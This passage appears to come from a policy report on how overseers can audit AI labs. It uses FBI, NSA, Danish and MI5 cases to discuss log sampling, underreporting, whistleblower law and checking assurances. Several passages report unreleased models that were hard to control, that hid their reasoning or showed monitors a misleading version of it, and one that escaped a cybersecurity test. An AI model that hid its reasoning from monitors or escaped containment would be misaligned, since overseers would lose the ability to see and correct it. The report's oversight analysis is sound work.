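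Breaches at the FBI were clustered in this way. The employee who ran 43 searches for junk mail accounted for more than a quarter of the 149 noncompliant searches in the NSD's office reviews. If the lawyers had reviewed a different office instead of that employee's, the breach rate might have been about 1 per cent rather than 1.4. Across the office reviews and the random sample, the NSD also found 66 searches for Americans' data that staff had labelled as searches for foreigners. One employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of those mistakes. An overseer should therefore ask how many people were behind a set of breaches, since retraining one person is much easier than changing how a whole office works.

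### The FBI's national security letters

A national security letter is a demand for phone, email or financial records that the FBI can issue without going to a judge. FBI staff had to report possible violations to headquarters. From 2003 to 2005 they identified 26 among more than 143,000 requests, so the problem would have looked tiny to anyone who had only those reports.

The Justice Department's Inspector General then checked a sample of 293 letters from 77 case files and found 22 possible breaches, some of them potentially illegal (Solomon and Gellman, 2007, *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests*). FBI staff had reported none of the 22, and had identified only slightly more possible violations in three years.

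The auditors' sample was not a statistical one, so it could have overstated the violation rate. The FBI then reviewed a random 10 per cent of its national security case files from 2003 to 2006. *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* (2008), a statement to Congress by the Inspector General, Glenn Fine, describes the results. The FBI's inspectors found violations at a rate of 9.43 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent in the earlier audit. They identified at least 640 possible violations, which suggested as many as 6,400 across all files. Staff had previously reported fewer than 2 per cent of those the inspectors found.

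That last figure is the strongest evidence here about self-reporting, because the inspectors could check whether anyone had reported each violation. A rough calculation from different numbers is consistent with it. Staff reported 26 possible violations from 2003 to 2005 and 84 in 2006, a total of 110, or 1.7 per cent of 6,400.

The real rate of violations was probably even higher. Fine's office re-examined case files at three field offices and found violations that the FBI's inspectors had missed. For a significant number of letters, the FBI could not find the information companies had sent in reply, so nobody could check whether they had sent too much.

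Fine thought that much of the jump from 26 reports in three years to 84 in one came from the attention drawn by his first audit, which was under way in 2006, along with more training and oversight. When self-reports rise after an audit begins, the most likely explanation is that staff are reporting a larger share of their breaches, so an overseer should be slow to treat the increase as bad news.

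The FBI made more than 192,000 requests from 2003 to 2006. The 6,400 violations are only 3.3 per cent of that number, which seems to contradict the 9.43 per cent rate. The rate is probably a share of letters, and one letter can contain several requests. An official could therefore make the rate look lower by dividing violations by requests instead of letters.

Even a perfect sample of national security letters would have missed what Fine considered the most serious abuse. The FBI had used more than 700 "exigent letters" to obtain phone records from three companies without first issuing national security letters. These exigent letters claimed an emergency and contained inaccurate statements.

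### What the audits of FBI searches found

Several audits since 2020 have examined the FBI's searches of surveillance data, and their designs differ. The two internal audits covered both Section 702 data and data collected under individual FISA court orders, while the NSD figures cover only Section 702 data.

| Searches made | Reviewer | Searches reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI internal auditors | Sample of 2,159 | 82 per cent met the query standard |
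| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI internal auditors | Sample of 558 | 96 per cent met the query standard |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | NSD | All 9,089 labelled as U.S. person queries | 127 noncompliant (1.4 per cent) |
| May and June 2024 | NSD | Random sample of 498 other searches | 4 noncompliant (0.8 per cent) |
| Periods of 60 to 90 days, April 2024 to January 2025 | NSD | 10,667 other searches, in 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 149 noncompliant (1.4 per cent) |

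The rise from 82 to 96 per cent is too large to be due to chance. If both samples were random, each figure should be accurate to within about two percentage points. The second audit was meant to test whether new controls had worked, but NSD staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the auditors had become better at applying the query standard between audits. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a change in how the auditors assessed searches. The NSD's own reviews also showed improvement. The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to less than 1 per cent in the year from April 2024.

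An overseer should also ask what the breaches were. Of the 127 noncompliant U.S. person queries, 68 failed the query standard. In 37 of those, the user had mistyped the search term, and in another 13 the query was too broad, usually because the user forgot to apply an approved limit. In the other 18, or 0.2 per cent of all queries, staff lacked enough facts to justify the query. Most of the remaining noncompliant queries lacked the required approval, and 23 of those occurred in the first two months after Congress introduced the requirement.

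The mislabelled searches are more worrying than the typing errors. Of the 149 noncompliant searches in the office reviews, 64 were U.S. person queries that staff had labelled as something else, and in 57 of those the user had not obtained a lawyer's approval. Together with two more from the random sample, the mislabelled searches made up 0.6 per cent of the searches reviewed. At that rate, every 100,000 searches labelled as foreign would include about 600 searches for Americans' data, all of them outside the NSD's full review.

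All these NSD figures depend on the NSD's own legal judgments. The Inspector General did not recheck individual searches in 2025, although Fine's office had rechecked case files for its 2008 report.

### Why 98.6 per cent can coexist with a large gap

The 127 breaches among 9,089 labelled searches give a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. That figure leaves out any U.S. person queries made through the participants filter, which the log did not record.

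Nobody knows how many searches went unlogged, and the log would look the same whatever the number. If all of them broke the rules, the true compliance rate was about 89 per cent with 1,000 unlogged searches, and about 49 per cent with as many unlogged searches as logged ones.

A bigger sample can't solve this problem, because the NSD had already read every labelled entry and its figure had no sampling error. The only remedy is to look for activity outside the log, either through staff demonstrations or by comparing the log with another record of the same activity. An overseer who publishes a compliance rate should state the known gaps in the same sentence, as in "98.6 per cent of logged and labelled searches complied; we could not count searches made through the filter."

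### How many breaches staff report themselves

The NSD identified 127 breaches among labelled U.S. person queries. Three FBI field offices reported four more themselves, of which three were typing errors and one was a search without a lawyer's approval. Staff therefore reported 4 of the 131 known breaches, or about 3 per cent.

The 3 per cent is close to the figure for national security letters but is much weaker evidence. FBI staff knew that NSD lawyers would read every labelled search, so they had little reason to report a breach the lawyers were about to find. Many may not have noticed that they had mistyped an email address. Others may have reported a breach only because they expected the lawyers to catch it. The 3 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than the share staff would report if nobody were checking.

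To measure underreporting more accurately, the overseer should close the list of self-reports before announcing an audit, then sample records from the period the list covers. Suppose a lab ran 50,000 sessions last quarter and reported 50 breaches. The overseer reads 3,000 random sessions and finds 30 breaches. That rate of 1 per cent implies about 500 breaches in the whole quarter, so the lab reported roughly one in ten. As a check, about three of the 30 should be on the lab's list. If all 30 are on it, either the lab influenced which sessions were sampled or the lab and the overseer are counting different things.

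Reviewers miss breaches too, and an overseer can estimate how many by having two reviewers read the same records separately. If one finds 40 breaches, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. Between them they found 50, so both missed about 10. The true number is probably higher, because some breaches are hard to spot, and both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

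The FBI's internal auditors and the NSD could have run such a test, since they were reviewing the same searches. But the auditors shared their worksheet with the NSD, and each group's findings could influence the other's. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General decided that comparing their results was impractical. If the two groups had kept their findings separate for even one week in ten, they could have measured how much each was missing.

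Self-reports can also mislead an organization about where to look. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied FBI "assessments", preliminary inquiries that agents can open without any particular factual basis. The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 of them from 2018 to 2024. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) counted about 160 self-reports of substantial noncompliance in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. The FBI's compliance unit had compared self-reports with audit results and concluded that staff were underreporting noncompliance.

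The FBI nevertheless relied on self-reports to decide which topics its compliance audits should cover. If agents seldom reported problems with assessments, auditors might never examine assessments and so never learn that agents were failing to report. FBI officials told GAO that they also used other information, such as inspection results, but could not document how it had affected their decisions about assessments. The FBI did inspect each field office every four or five years, and the Justice Department reviewed a sample of national security assessments at each office about every four years. GAO recommended that the FBI look into other ways of finding noncompliance between audits, and the FBI agreed.

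A lab could fall into the same circular pattern by auditing only the teams that file the most incident reports, which may be its most honest teams. An overseer can break the pattern by reserving part of every audit, perhaps a fifth, for teams chosen at random, regardless of what they have reported.

### Which lab records an overseer could sample

Five kinds of record would cover most claims about internal deployment, if the lab keeps them.

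| Record | What to check in each one | What the list may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | Did the model stay within its permissions, with monitoring on? | Sessions started directly on the computing cluster |
| Access grants | Did the person need access, and did it end when the need did? | Shared accounts and copies of the weights |
| Approvals | Did the right person sign before the work began? | Work that nobody submitted for approval, and refusals |
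| Monitoring alerts | Did someone investigate, and was their conclusion right? | Sessions that should have triggered an alert but didn't |
| Evaluation runs | Did the team test the version in use and report every result? | Abandoned or repeated runs |

The overseer can often use one kind of record to test another. To check approvals, it should take a random sample of sessions and look for the approval each one needed, because the approval file covers only work that somebody submitted. To check monitoring, it should read some sessions that raised no alert, because a sample of alerts can reveal false alarms but not missed breaches.

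Some of these lists will be short enough to read in full. A lab may grant access to its newest model's weights only a few dozen times a year, and a single bad grant could lead to a theft. The lab may run millions of agent sessions in that time, so the overseer will have to sample those.

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, so it keeps at least some session records, though its earlier search had missed a batch. Before sampling such a collection, an overseer would need to know everywhere the lab stores transcripts and how soon it deletes them. The overseer would also have to ask separately about records of access grants, approvals and dismissed alerts, because a lab that keeps transcripts may not keep those.

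Even when a sample from a very large set of records contains no breaches, the rest may contain many. In Anthropic's search, Claude did not review about 472 million of the transcripts. If an overseer read 3,000 of those at random and found no breaches, the upper limit on the breach rate would be one in 1,000, which still allows for 472,000 transcripts with breaches. To lower that limit to 1,000 transcripts, the overseer would have to read about 1.4 million and find no breaches.

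An AI model can read 1.4 million transcripts, which is too many for people to read, but somebody needs to measure how often it misses a breach. The overseer could plant 200 transcripts containing known breaches among the real ones. If the model flags 160 of them, it catches about 80 per cent, so finding 40 genuine breaches would suggest that there are about 50 in the transcripts it read. Because planted breaches are often easier to spot than real ones, the overseer should also have people read a few thousand randomly chosen transcripts that the model passed as clean. It should keep the planted transcripts from the lab until the test is over so that nobody can tune the model to find them.

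## Receiving reports from insiders

An overseer that samples a lab's logs can find only what the lab recorded, whatever sampling method it uses, but employees often know about things the logs leave out. Any FBI employee who used the participants filter could have told an auditor that it never required users to give a reason, and MI5 staff knew about the "ungoverned spaces" in their computer system three years before the Commissioner did.

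Insiders can also explain why somebody broke a rule. A log may show that an analyst looked up a woman's phone number, but not that she was his girlfriend. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that he knew of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. One employee had listened in on nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women. Investigators found out after one of the women, who worked for the US government, told another government employee that she suspected it.

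The outside audits that labs can commission today could miss a system that managers had hidden, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. One engineer who works on that system could reveal it in an email. But insiders' reports are a poor measure of how common breaches are. If ten people report problems at one lab and nobody does at another, the first lab's staff may trust the reporting channel more.

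### What a working channel needs

Suppose an engineer learns that another team has been running an unreleased model on a separate machine with monitoring switched off, although the lab promised in its safety framework to monitor all internal use. She wants to make a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing for which the law protects an insider from retaliation, but whether she can depends on how the reporting channel is designed.

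**Who may report.** If the law protects only employees, she has no protection if she works for a contractor that tests the lab's models.

If the law protects only reports of illegal conduct, an insider has to work out whether breaking a safety framework is illegal. A better channel accepts reports of broken laws, broken public commitments and serious danger, and lets the recipient work out which of them involve illegal conduct.

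When an employee discovers that monitoring has been switched off, her manager could fix the problem fastest, but may also have ordered it. She therefore needs the option of reporting directly to the overseer.

To keep secrets safe, an insider should be able to tell the overseer which machine to look at without copying anything from it. The overseer needs secure storage and staff who are allowed to see the material. The insider's confidentiality agreement must not forbid the report.

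Whoever receives an insider's report should acknowledge it, secure the relevant logs before the lab learns of the complaint, and tell the insider the outcome by a set date.

If a lab fires an employee a month after she makes a report, the lab holds nearly all the evidence about why. A workable retaliation law requires her to show that the report contributed to the decision, then requires the lab to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

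### Edward Snowden and the NSA's audit

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had copied them while working for the NSA in Hawaii. The first was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over, every day, records of its customers' calls.

That August the Post published an internal NSA audit from May 2012. It counted 2,776 incidents of the agency collecting, storing, accessing or sharing protected communications without authority in the previous 12 months. Most were unintentional. Some resulted from typing errors, and others occurred when foreigners under surveillance carried their phones into the United States. The most serious included a violation of a court order and the unauthorised use of data about more than 3,000 Americans and green-card holders. The audit covered only the NSA's headquarters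 and other sites around Washington, so the figure for the whole agency must have been higher.

Overseers already knew about much of what Snowden revealed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the phone records programme since 2006, and in 2009 it found that the NSA had been breaking the programme's rules from the start. The intelligence committees had also received briefings. In March 2013 Senator Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and added, "not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so.

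Senator Feinstein, the intelligence committee's chair, did not have a copy of the audit until the Post asked her staff about it. The surveillance court's chief judge, Reggie Walton, told the newspaper that the court could not itself investigate noncompliance and had to rely on what the government reported.

The two leaks therefore helped in different ways. The leaked audit gave an overseer a document the NSA could have sent her a year earlier. The Verizon order contained nothing new to the judges, but its release let opponents of the programme argue against it in open court. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

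Snowden could have gone through official channels, to the NSA's inspector general and, through him, to Congress. But a 2012 presidential directive against retaliation did not clearly protect contractors like him, and Congress gave them statutory protection only in 2018. He also cited the case of Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained internally and to Congress before talking to a reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies, then dropped those charges in 2011 in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

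Snowden says that he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA released only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute, which was more a question than a complaint. Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, suggested in 2014 that his office could have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood. A complaint about the phone programme would probably have ended that way. The judges had approved the programme and the committees knew about it, so an inspector general would have seen no violation to report.

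In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee unanimously concluded that Snowden was not a whistleblower. It found that most of the roughly 1.5 million documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that the disclosures had done great damage. His defenders point to the appeals court's ruling and the change in the law. The two sides are largely judging different documents. Official channels probably would not have ended the phone programme. That is a reasonable defence of leaking the Verizon order, but it doesn't justify taking files about unrelated military programmes.

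### The inspector general route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set up the official route for employees and contractors to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. They take the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Insiders can approach the committees directly if the inspector general doesn't forward the complaint accurately, but they must first notify the agency head and follow directions for contacting the committees securely. Congress has amended the rules several times, so the current ones may differ from this description.

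The route's main weakness is that complaints pass through the agency's leadership. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found it credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence consulted the Justice Department, which advised that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and he held it past the seven-day deadline for sending it to Congress. Congress learned of the complaint from Atkinson but received the text only in late September, after a public dispute. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

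Protection against retaliation is also weak. The 1998 Act contained none, despite its name. Later rules forbid reprisals but generally send the insider's claim back to inspectors general instead of to a court. The definition of an urgent concern also excludes differences of opinion about policy, so an analyst who thinks a lawful programme is reckless can't report it as one.

### The Danish military intelligence service

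In November 2019, one or more whistleblowers used the official channel to give Denmark's Intelligence Oversight Board a large amount of material about the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, and the board acted on it. The board checks whether the service, which handles foreign and military intelligence, obeys the rules on information about people in Denmark. The board had a legal right to any information it needed.

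In August 2020 the board announced that the service had withheld crucial information from it and given it false information between 2014 and 2020. It also accused the service of unlawfully passing on a considerable amount of data about Danish citizens, failing to follow up on signs of spying inside the Defence Ministry, and improperly handling information about a member of the board's own staff. The defence minister suspended the service's head and several other officials. The Danish broadcaster DR reported that the case concerned cooperation with the NSA on tapping internet cables.

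The government then set up a commission under a High Court judge, Michael Kistrup. In December 2021 the commission reported that it had found no basis for criticising the service or the suspended officials.

The public can't tell which body was right, because the board's analysis and the commission's full report are both secret. They may have disagreed about the facts or about the law, for example over what the service had to volunteer to a board with a limited remit. The commission's conclusion deserves some extra weight because the commission came second and had the board's accusations to test. But it could conclude that nobody deserved criticism without finding that the board had received everything it needed.

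The board had inspected the service for more than five years without making such accusations, so the whistleblowers plainly changed what it could see. An overseer in its position should prepare findings that a second body can check. For each accusation, it should list the question it asked, the answer it received, the document that seems to contradict that answer, and the rule that required disclosure, so that if another reviewer disagrees, both can identify exactly where.

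### What the law offers lab employees

Three legal schemes matter most for people who work at AI labs, but one of them is still a bill.

| | California (SB 53 and the Labor Code) | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Proposed |
| Who it protects | Employees; only "covered employees" for dangers that break no law | Staff, former staff, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Employees, former employees and contractors |
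| What they may report | Violations of law, including SB 53; catastrophic danger | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | Government authorities; managers; colleagues able to fix the problem | Company channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators and Congress |

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to employees who report that a lab has broken its commitments. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of the Act, including a lab's failure to follow its own safety framework, a misleading statement about that framework, or a failure to report a critical safety incident. The engineer who found the unmonitored model would therefore have good protection in California.

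An employee would have a weaker basis for a report if the lab's framework were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 per cent. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the Act, and she would struggle to show that it had broken a promise to monitor internal use "as appropriate".

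When a danger involves no violation of law, the Act protects only covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, so if an employee expects a model to cause 49 deaths, the danger falls just below the threshold. New York's general whistleblower law can cover a danger to a single person.

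Contractors lost their protection while the bill was going through the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. Excluding contractors matters because labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

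Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The text published by FindLaw requires monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This avoids the flaw that let an agency head hold up the Ukraine complaint. But an employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", which is harder to show. An employee who reported an honest hunch could follow the channel's rules, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the lab fired her.

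### Proving retaliation

Under SB 53, a covered employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the lab's action against her. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Tech Policy Press points out that the Act doesn't specify what permanent relief would involve.

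The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of SB 53's limit for other violations and a negligible sum for a large developer. Damages and legal fees from a private lawsuit could cost the developer far more, but the employee would have to sue.

A recent dispute shows why the burden of proof matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Her concerns also probably would not have counted as catastrophic risk under SB 53.

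In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising concerns about its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) dates the firing to September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to xAI's leadership. SB 53 was not yet in force then, so he has to rely on other laws.

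Employees in California can report to the Attorney General, though that office has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve a violation of the law. Labs send their incident notices to the Office of Emergency Services. The two offices should compare files, because if an employee describes an incident that the lab never reported, the Attorney General may have found a second violation. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. The office will need one to judge whether a claim about a model evading control makes sense.

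### Europe's channel and the federal bill

The EU's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. The office can receive anonymous reports and send questions back through the channel. Since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has covered such reports. It requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. If a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other grounds for its actions.

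Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has the expertise to handle them. They should be careful, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and may not help someone a lab fires in San Francisco, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its recipients. If the report is about a model that the lab uses only internally, it is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers that model, although the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to think their report fell within the directive's scope.

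The federal bill, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help most with danger that is not yet illegal. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues trace this test to decades of federal law. Their example is the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. OnLabor's example is chatbots that encourage emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes, a danger that would probably meet the federal test but not California's.

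In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but POGO, a watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate version had failed to reach the floor. The amendment had not become law by early December.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that would override state AI laws, contains its own whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. Anyone comparing such a draft with SB 53 should check whether it would still protect employees who report a lab for breaking its own safety framework. Grassley's bill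 does not protect those reports unless the broken promise also violates federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed.

Some lab employees also have older protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. The act became more relevant to Anthropic's employees when the company went public in November 2026. If a listed lab told investors that it monitored all internal use and an employee knew this was false, she might be able to report the claim as a misleading statement to shareholders.

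### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million. After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

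That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. California has since enacted part of this in SB 53, which bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects, and requires an anonymous internal channel. The law does not bar retaliation against staff for going public after other channels have failed.

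Companies have made some promises of their own. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. That same year, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven leading companies, only OpenAI had published its whole whistleblowing policy.

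An overseer should check more than the published policy. It can ask for every template the lab has used for employment and severance agreements, and interview a few people who left recently about what they signed. It can also submit a test report through the internal channel and see who receives it and how long the reply takes.

### The fears that employees described to Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports concerns from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before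 safety.

SB 53 would treat these concerns very differently, with the clearest protection for reports of the hidden reasoning. If that reasoning met the Act's trigger for deceptive models, the lab would have to notify the state, and any employee could report its failure to do so. The lab would have no such duty if the deception appeared only in a test designed to produce it.

A covered employee could probably report a model that staff cannot contain, but would need to explain how it might cause a catastrophe. Other employees would need to report a broken rule, such as a promise in the safety framework to keep such a model off the company's main network. The federal bill would make reporting easier by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger without requiring the employee to predict more than 50 casualties.

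Neither would protect an employee's opinion that training should stop, or that executives care too much about money, unless the employee tied it to a specific danger or violation. The same goes for an Anthropic researcher's written claim that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) covered his public resignation in September. The charge is serious and he was well placed to make it, but an overseer can't check it against a log.

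Axios's sources also spoke to a journalist, and SB 53 does not list journalists as recipients of protected reports. An employee who reported a containment failure to the Attorney General would be protected, but not for telling a reporter about the same failure. The EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

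OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. An overseer could follow this up without first identifying the sources or deciding whether their fears are justified. It could ask each company for the results of every containment test on its unreleased models since September, with the date, the model version and what the company did after each failure.

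### False reports, secrets and small teams

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may see that monitoring is off on one machine without knowing that another system records everything the machine does. Other employees may exaggerate because they are angry at a manager. SB 53's reasonable-cause test protects employees who make an honest mistake but not those who invent a claim. The overseer should treat every report as a lead and ask what records would exist if it were true. For example, an unmonitored model still uses electricity and computing time, and somebody had to copy its weights onto the machine. The overseer should also give the lab a chance to explain before publishing anything.

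Labs have some reason to worry that a report will reveal dangerous details, since a memo describing how badly a lab protects its weights would help a thief. This is a reason to provide a secure official channel, because an employee who has nowhere safe to report may go to the press. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. An overseer can reduce the risk further by asking for the names and locations of documents instead of copies, then collecting what it needs during an inspection. It should also tell people not to take files unrelated to their concern.

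Anonymity is hardest to preserve in small teams. If only five people know about the separate machine and an inspector asks for it by name the morning after a report, the lab will start guessing who reported it. The inspector could instead request the same records from six teams as part of a routine audit, or interview each team member alone and ask everyone the same questions. These steps take time, so when the danger is urgent the overseer may have to act in a way that exposes its source. It should tell the engineer about this risk before she decides how much to disclose.

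An overseer can start preparing for possible retaliation on the day an employee reports her lab. With her consent, it should keep a dated copy of her report and of any recent performance reviews she has. If the lab later says it fired her for poor work, a court can compare that explanation with what her managers wrote before they knew about the report.

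## Checking assurances against independent evidence

An overseer can test an assurance more rigorously by comparing it with evidence that the organization did not produce and cannot alter, such as another person's recording of a phone call, a cloud company's bill or a website's log. A court that compares a fired employee's old performance reviews with the lab's reason for firing her is using a weaker test, because the lab wrote both.

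The overseer first identifies who outside the organization would have evidence if an assurance were false. It gets that evidence directly from them before asking the organization to explain any discrepancy. MI5 gave the same false assurance to the High Court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and IPCO, and maintained it for almost three years, backing down only after its lawyers heard a journalist's recording.

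### The calls about Agent X

In 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating a right-wing extremist and MI5 informant now known as Agent X. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is an informant. If it denied that some people were informants, its silence about others would reveal that they were, which could get them killed.

That June, MI5's head of communications, whom the court papers call Officer 2, phoned De Simone and told him that X was an informant, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a broadcast. They spoke nine times, and two of the calls lasted at least 40 minutes, according to Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain's High Court judgment in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025).

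By late 2021 the BBC planned to name X in a programme alleging that he had abused two women and had told one of them, known as Beth, about his work for MI5 in order to terrorise her. In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the broadcast. An MI5 deputy director, known as Witness A, said in written evidence that in the June 2020 discussions MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. Witness A had not personally spoken to De Simone.

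The judge relied on this evidence in deciding how much of the case to hear in secret, without the BBC. He banned the BBC from naming X but let it report the rest of the story. He might have imposed the same ban if he had known the truth, and the BBC has not asked the court to lift it. Beth later sued MI5 in the tribunal, where secrecy about X's role kept key evidence from her, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

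### How the false account survived questioning

Special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who represent a party shut out of secret hearings, were the first to doubt MI5's account. In February 2022 they asked for MI5's notes of the calls. The government replied that there were none, and argued that MI5 would have recorded any departure from its policy, so the lack of a record showed that it had followed the policy. Carr and colleagues thought the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident, because it had nothing to check its account against.

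The advocates then sent 11 questions, including what searches MI5 had made and how Witness A knew what was said. MI5 answered five days before the main hearing. It had not searched for notes, because the officer who made the calls said he had taken none. It claimed to have no policy of writing up all calls with journalists, although its media policy required staff to do so. It also refused to provide a statement from Officer 2, calling this unnecessary. Officer 2 later told investigators that he had "almost certainly" taken notes at the time but no longer had them.

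The government also relied on De Simone's failure to contradict MI5. But he had told the court that Witness A's account differed from his recollection "in various respects", though he had not said outright that MI5 had confirmed X's role. He could not respond to MI5's answers to the advocates because he was not allowed to see them until 2025.

IPCO's inspectors got closer to the truth in August 2022, when they examined MI5's documents and found a record authorising Officer 2 to reveal X's role if he thought it necessary. Their draft report, which MI5 received in February 2023, concluded that he had done so. MI5 firmly denied it. IPCO asked for documents from the time, first at a meeting in April and then in a letter from the Commissioner in December (IPCO, 2025). MI5 had none to offer, so it sent copies of its High Court evidence. IPCO removed the finding from its final report in March 2024.

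The High Court evidence that seemed to corroborate MI5's denial to IPCO came from the same source, because Witness A had relied on what Officer 2 told him. IPCO was in effect counting one man's word twice, and could have discovered this by asking Witness A where he got his information. IPCO has explained that whether the disclosure happened was not material to its inspection, because MI5 should have kept a clear record either way, and its report kept the criticism of MI5's record-keeping. But IPCO had also been right about the disclosure, and it dropped that finding without any new evidence from the time of the calls.

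### The recording and two flawed investigations

In June 2024 the tribunal ruled that MI5 could go on refusing to confirm X's role in Beth's case. It accepted that MI5 had gone to "extensive lengths" to uphold its policy. That November De Simone told MI5 the BBC planned to report that MI5's evidence was false. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by "the entirety" of Witness A's account, and invited De Simone to provide evidence.

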